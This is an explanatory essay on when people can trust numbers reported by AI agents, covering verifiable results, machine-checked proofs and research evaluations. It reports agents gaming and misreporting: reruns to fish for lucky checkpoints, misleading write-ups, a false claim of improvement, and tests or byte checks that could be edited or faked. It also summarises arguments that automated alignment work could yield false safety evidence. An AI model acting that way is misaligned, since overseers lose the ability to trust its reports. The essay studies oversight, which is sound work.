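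A person can also question the agent partway through a run, as Arcadia's team did with its check-ins. This is quick and sometimes very informative, but an agent's answers about itself are weak evidence. Suppose 2.4% of agents are cheating, 40% of those admit it when asked, and no honest agent ever confesses. An admission then proves that the agent is cheating, but a denial lowers the probability only from 2.4% to 1.5%.

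An honest agent can also be wrong about how well its work will score. Cole and colleagues asked models to forecast each of their runs' scores on the hidden cases. All fourteen models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. The ranges they gave with 80% confidence contained the true score in only 55% of runs. In half the runs, the agent had mentioned that its work might not carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated.

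The models were better at comparing their own attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast captured 41% of the gain that would have come from choosing the best attempt in hindsight. Asking an agent which of its versions is best, or what it is currently trying, therefore makes more sense than asking whether the work is good enough to use.

### What each option costs in human time

The table assumes 1,000 finished items, five minutes to read each, and the problem and error rates used above. It leaves out the time needed to build the measures.

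| Option | Human time |
|---|---|
| Checking a new measure or gate on 50 short examples | 50 minutes, once |
| Rating 80 items to set the weights of a combined score | 6.7 hours, once |
| Checking a hidden measure on 50 short examples | 50 minutes, and again for each replacement |
| Reading the ten top-scoring items | 50 minutes |
| Reading a random sample of 124 items | 10.3 hours |
| Checking 67 flags from a model that read everything | 5.6 hours |
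| Reading 100 items that the model did not flag | 8.3 hours |
| Reading one answer from each of 30 agents mid-run | 1 hour, at two minutes each |
| Reading everything | 83 hours |

The number of examples, 50, comes from Anthropic's study, in which researchers inspected roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers before accepting a benchmark. At one minute each, the inspection takes 50 minutes, which is little time for a measure that a program can then apply to every attempt.

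As the agents produce more, the time needed to check flags grows much faster than the time needed to check a random sample. With 10,000 items, the random sample still needs only 124, because its size depends on the problem rate and hardly at all on the total number of items. The number of flags rises to about 670, which would take 56 hours to check, so the person would have to read a random sample of the flags as well.

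## Deciding when one number is enough

Reading a random sample or checking a monitor's flags takes hours, so it helps to know when a person can skip both. A single result is enough if five conditions hold:

- The result covers everything the person wants from the work.
- Anyone can recheck it cheaply, without the agent's help.
- The agent cannot influence the check.
- Luck cannot make bad work pass.
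- The person can undo a mistaken acceptance.

Few jobs meet all five, but an easy way to undo mistakes can make up for some weakness elsewhere. If accepting good work gains 1 and accepting bad work loses *c*, accepting everything that passes is better than rejecting it when more than *c*/(1 + *c*) of the passing work is good. That share is 75% when the loss is 3, as in the earlier example. It is 9% if the person can fix a mistake at a loss of 0.1, and 99% if the loss is 99.

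### Answers that anyone can check

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number, one of a set that the security company RSA challenged people to factor into primes. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two factors, which Weis found with Claude in September 2026. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or about 1,100 GPUs running the whole time. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, which a laptop finishes in far less than a second. A reader can do part of the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

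All five conditions hold here, provided that the person copies RSA-896 from the original list rather than from the agent's report. A quick standard test confirms that both factors are prime. The agent can't influence arithmetic on someone else's computer. There are about 3 × 10¹³² primes with 135 digits, so guessing has almost no chance of succeeding, and a lucky guess would be just as correct. The person can multiply the factors before accepting them, so there is nothing to undo if they are wrong.

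The answer also remains valid regardless of claims about the method. Hall (2026), in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, looks into a viral post that credited "good old pencil and paper" for factoring RSA-260, a smaller number in the same series. Readers could doubt that claim and still trust the factors. But someone who wants to know how soon other encryption keys will become breakable needs to know the method and the cost, which can't be inferred from the factors. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, argues that conventional computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys.

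The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is nearly as easy to check. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of *n* complex numbers into another list of *n*. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that also consists of polynomials. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map, found with Claude Fable, that breaks this rule. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With the variables renamed, *F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) has these three parts:

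- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But *F* has no inverse, because it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is easy to check mentally, because only *z* is left when *x* and *y* are zero. Tao calls the whole verification extremely quick but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. The determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, and all of them cancel.

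The person still has to read what the result covers. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the counterexample with separate proof-checking software and extends it to every dimension above three. It makes no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

Decompilation, which means rebuilding a video game's source code from the finished program, meets the conditions less fully. The strictest test is to compile the rebuilt code and compare the output with the original game byte by byte. If every byte matches, the rebuilt game does exactly what the original does, and the match can't be due to luck. But a match doesn't show that people can read the code, and readable code is usually the goal. An agent could paste the original machine instructions into the source file as raw data and get a perfect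 match without rebuilding anything. The project needs a check that rejects pasted instructions, and someone has to read part of the code. If the new version only has to play like the original, the byte comparison doesn't help, and testers can judge only the situations they try.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At a page a minute, reading one would take about 520 eight-hour days.

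The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day without reading it in that sense. They confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
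3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of Mathlib's statement.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, so a bug in one checker would not have been enough to let a false proof through.

Software can do nearly all of this, but people have to judge whether the formal statement has the intended meaning and notice which statement the checkers accepted. For example, Alpöge announced a proof of a more general hypothesis, but the communities' certificate is for the ordinary one.

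It is easy to get a statement wrong. Suppose someone wants a proof that a sorting program works and writes the requirement as "the output is in order", but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the checker will rightly accept the proof. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, warns that a green checkmark "can still certify the wrong theorem". In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which contain the statement with the proof left blank. These settle the statement before the agent starts, though Rute adds that the statement itself may be wrong.

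How much a person has to read depends on the statement's length, not the proof's. Anthropic's agents used about six billion tokens to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement of the theorem was one line. For a full cryptographic protocol, a person may have to check a thousand lines, according to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Most of the human work in that project went into statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. The team still found this much easier than checking every argument by hand.

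### Research that no score covers

For most research, nobody can write the goal as a statement that a program can check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper, SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

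Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the agent claimed it had. Even the 15% depended on people reading the work. A generous interpretation gives 35%, but Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times, because Sol's method slowed training, and left out gains that fell outside the task.

Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs to get lucky scores, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reader could have checked each sentence and still been misled.

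The project's highest score is the least informative because GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, earned it by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had evidently seen in training. The goal was to invent a method, but the score measured only how well a method worked. The test also used just one human method for comparison, so the 15% shouldn't be read as a general measure of how close agents are to replacing researchers.

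In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' studies as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

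The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faults on rented GPUs, running hundreds of experiments, and supplying code that reproduced their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so someone who rechecked every figure would probably have found little to object to. The problem was the agents' judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind could work.

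A verdict from another AI model would have been right in this case, but it isn't clear how far to trust one. The agents' own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the experts' objections. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell from this study whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one. A more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that in their final reports.

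Conference acceptance is a poor single number too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 such papers is accepted is 88%.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result.

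### When a mistaken acceptance cannot be undone

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a case where both the measurement and the chance to undo a mistake are missing. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and some developers hope to hand more and more of it to agents. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce convincing but false evidence that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Their argument runs as follows:

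1. Before releasing a model, developers need an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because a safe test cannot include a real chance to do serious harm. Researchers measure proxies instead, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*: they have no clear criteria, and people get them wrong in systematic ways.
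3. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. Copies of one model may also share the same mistakes.
4. Most sciences correct errors by testing ideas and seeing what fails. Here, the failure could be the release of a dangerous model.

Combining the evidence is difficult even if each study is sound on its own. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion if they are independent, but one in ten if they all depend on the same assumption and it has a 10% chance of being false.

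Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but to confirm that it has, someone would still have to judge the hard task. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones people can make, for example by having two agents debate it. The existing methods don't handle pieces of evidence whose errors are connected.

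The best reply to Bowkis is probably that many alignment failures are already measurable. Chen and colleagues make this point, though not in response to Bowkis. Their agents improved on hidden benchmarks, which suggests that some alignment research can progress by improving scores, like other engineering. If a chatbot flatters users, developers can also observe the failure after release and correct it.

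This reply seems right about choosing between training methods for today's models. It doesn't answer the worry about a much more capable model, because someone still has to judge what a benchmark result implies about behavior the benchmark cannot test. But Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often errors in that judgment would occur, and human researchers make them too. A company could reasonably let agents' scores decide which training method to use, but not whether to release a much more capable model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

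### Questions to ask before accepting a number

The conditions become more useful as questions, in this order:

1. If the number is correct, does the person have everything they wanted? If not, someone has to examine whatever is missing, and the next three questions apply only to the part that the number covers.
2. What does it cost to recheck the number without the agent? If the check is cheap, do it at once. Otherwise, recheck only the results that people will use.
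3. Could the agent have changed the evaluator, the data or the reported figure, or seen the answers? If so, use a clean evaluator and new data.
4. How many attempts did the agent make, and could the best of that many useless attempts have scored as well? If so, measure the winner again.
5. If the person accepts the work and it turns out to be bad, what happens before anyone notices, and can they reverse it? If the harm would be serious and permanent, someone should read the work even when the other answers are good.

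The question about the goal comes first because rechecking a number doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. The answers can differ a lot between jobs, as three examples show.

| | Factoring record | Overnight tuning run | Change to software that customers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the number cover the goal? | Yes, if the goal is the factors | Partly | No |
| What does a recheck cost? | One multiplication | Five minutes per run | Minutes for the tests, longer for the code |
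| Can the agent influence it? | No | Not if the evaluator is locked | Yes, if it can edit the tests |
| Can luck produce it? | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Can the person undo a mistake? | Nothing to undo | Yes, by restoring the old version | Depends on the change |

To check the factoring record, the person only needs to multiply the factors and compare the product with the original challenge number. The agent can therefore choose its own method and work unattended for days. But this checks only the result, and an agent that uses a thousand GPUs could overspend or disrupt other people's work. The person should set limits on spending and access beforehand, and read the bill and the list of machines the agent used afterwards.

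For the tuning run, the person should read the changes the agent kept, the results of several reruns, and a score on new data. They should also read the exact scoring rule. In Prime Intellect's contest, the baseline counted as 3,250 training steps on the public leaderboard but 3,290 under the company's own verification, so anyone who compared figures across the two rules could be off by 40 steps even if the code was the same.

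An agent can reasonably run all night and decide which changes to keep, because the person can discard everything in the morning. The agent shouldn't decide whether to use the result elsewhere. Karpathy's changes carried over to a larger model, but he learned that by training the larger model.

For the customer software, the person should review the code change, the list of tests the agent altered, and a demonstration in the environment that customers use. The agent can write, test and propose the change, but a person should approve the release. If a team has audited samples of similar changes and found few problems, it could let the agent release small, easily reversed ones. The recitation program described earlier went into live use, but its developers had held-out results as well as the score the agent saw.

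Releasing a change to a few customers first also helps, mainly with common faults. Suppose 2,000 customers get the new version. If a fault affects one customer in 500, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them will encounter it. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is 18%. Someone also has to notice and report the fault, and restoring the old version won't recover deleted records or recall a payment. So a person should read any change that can delete data or move money before any customer gets it.
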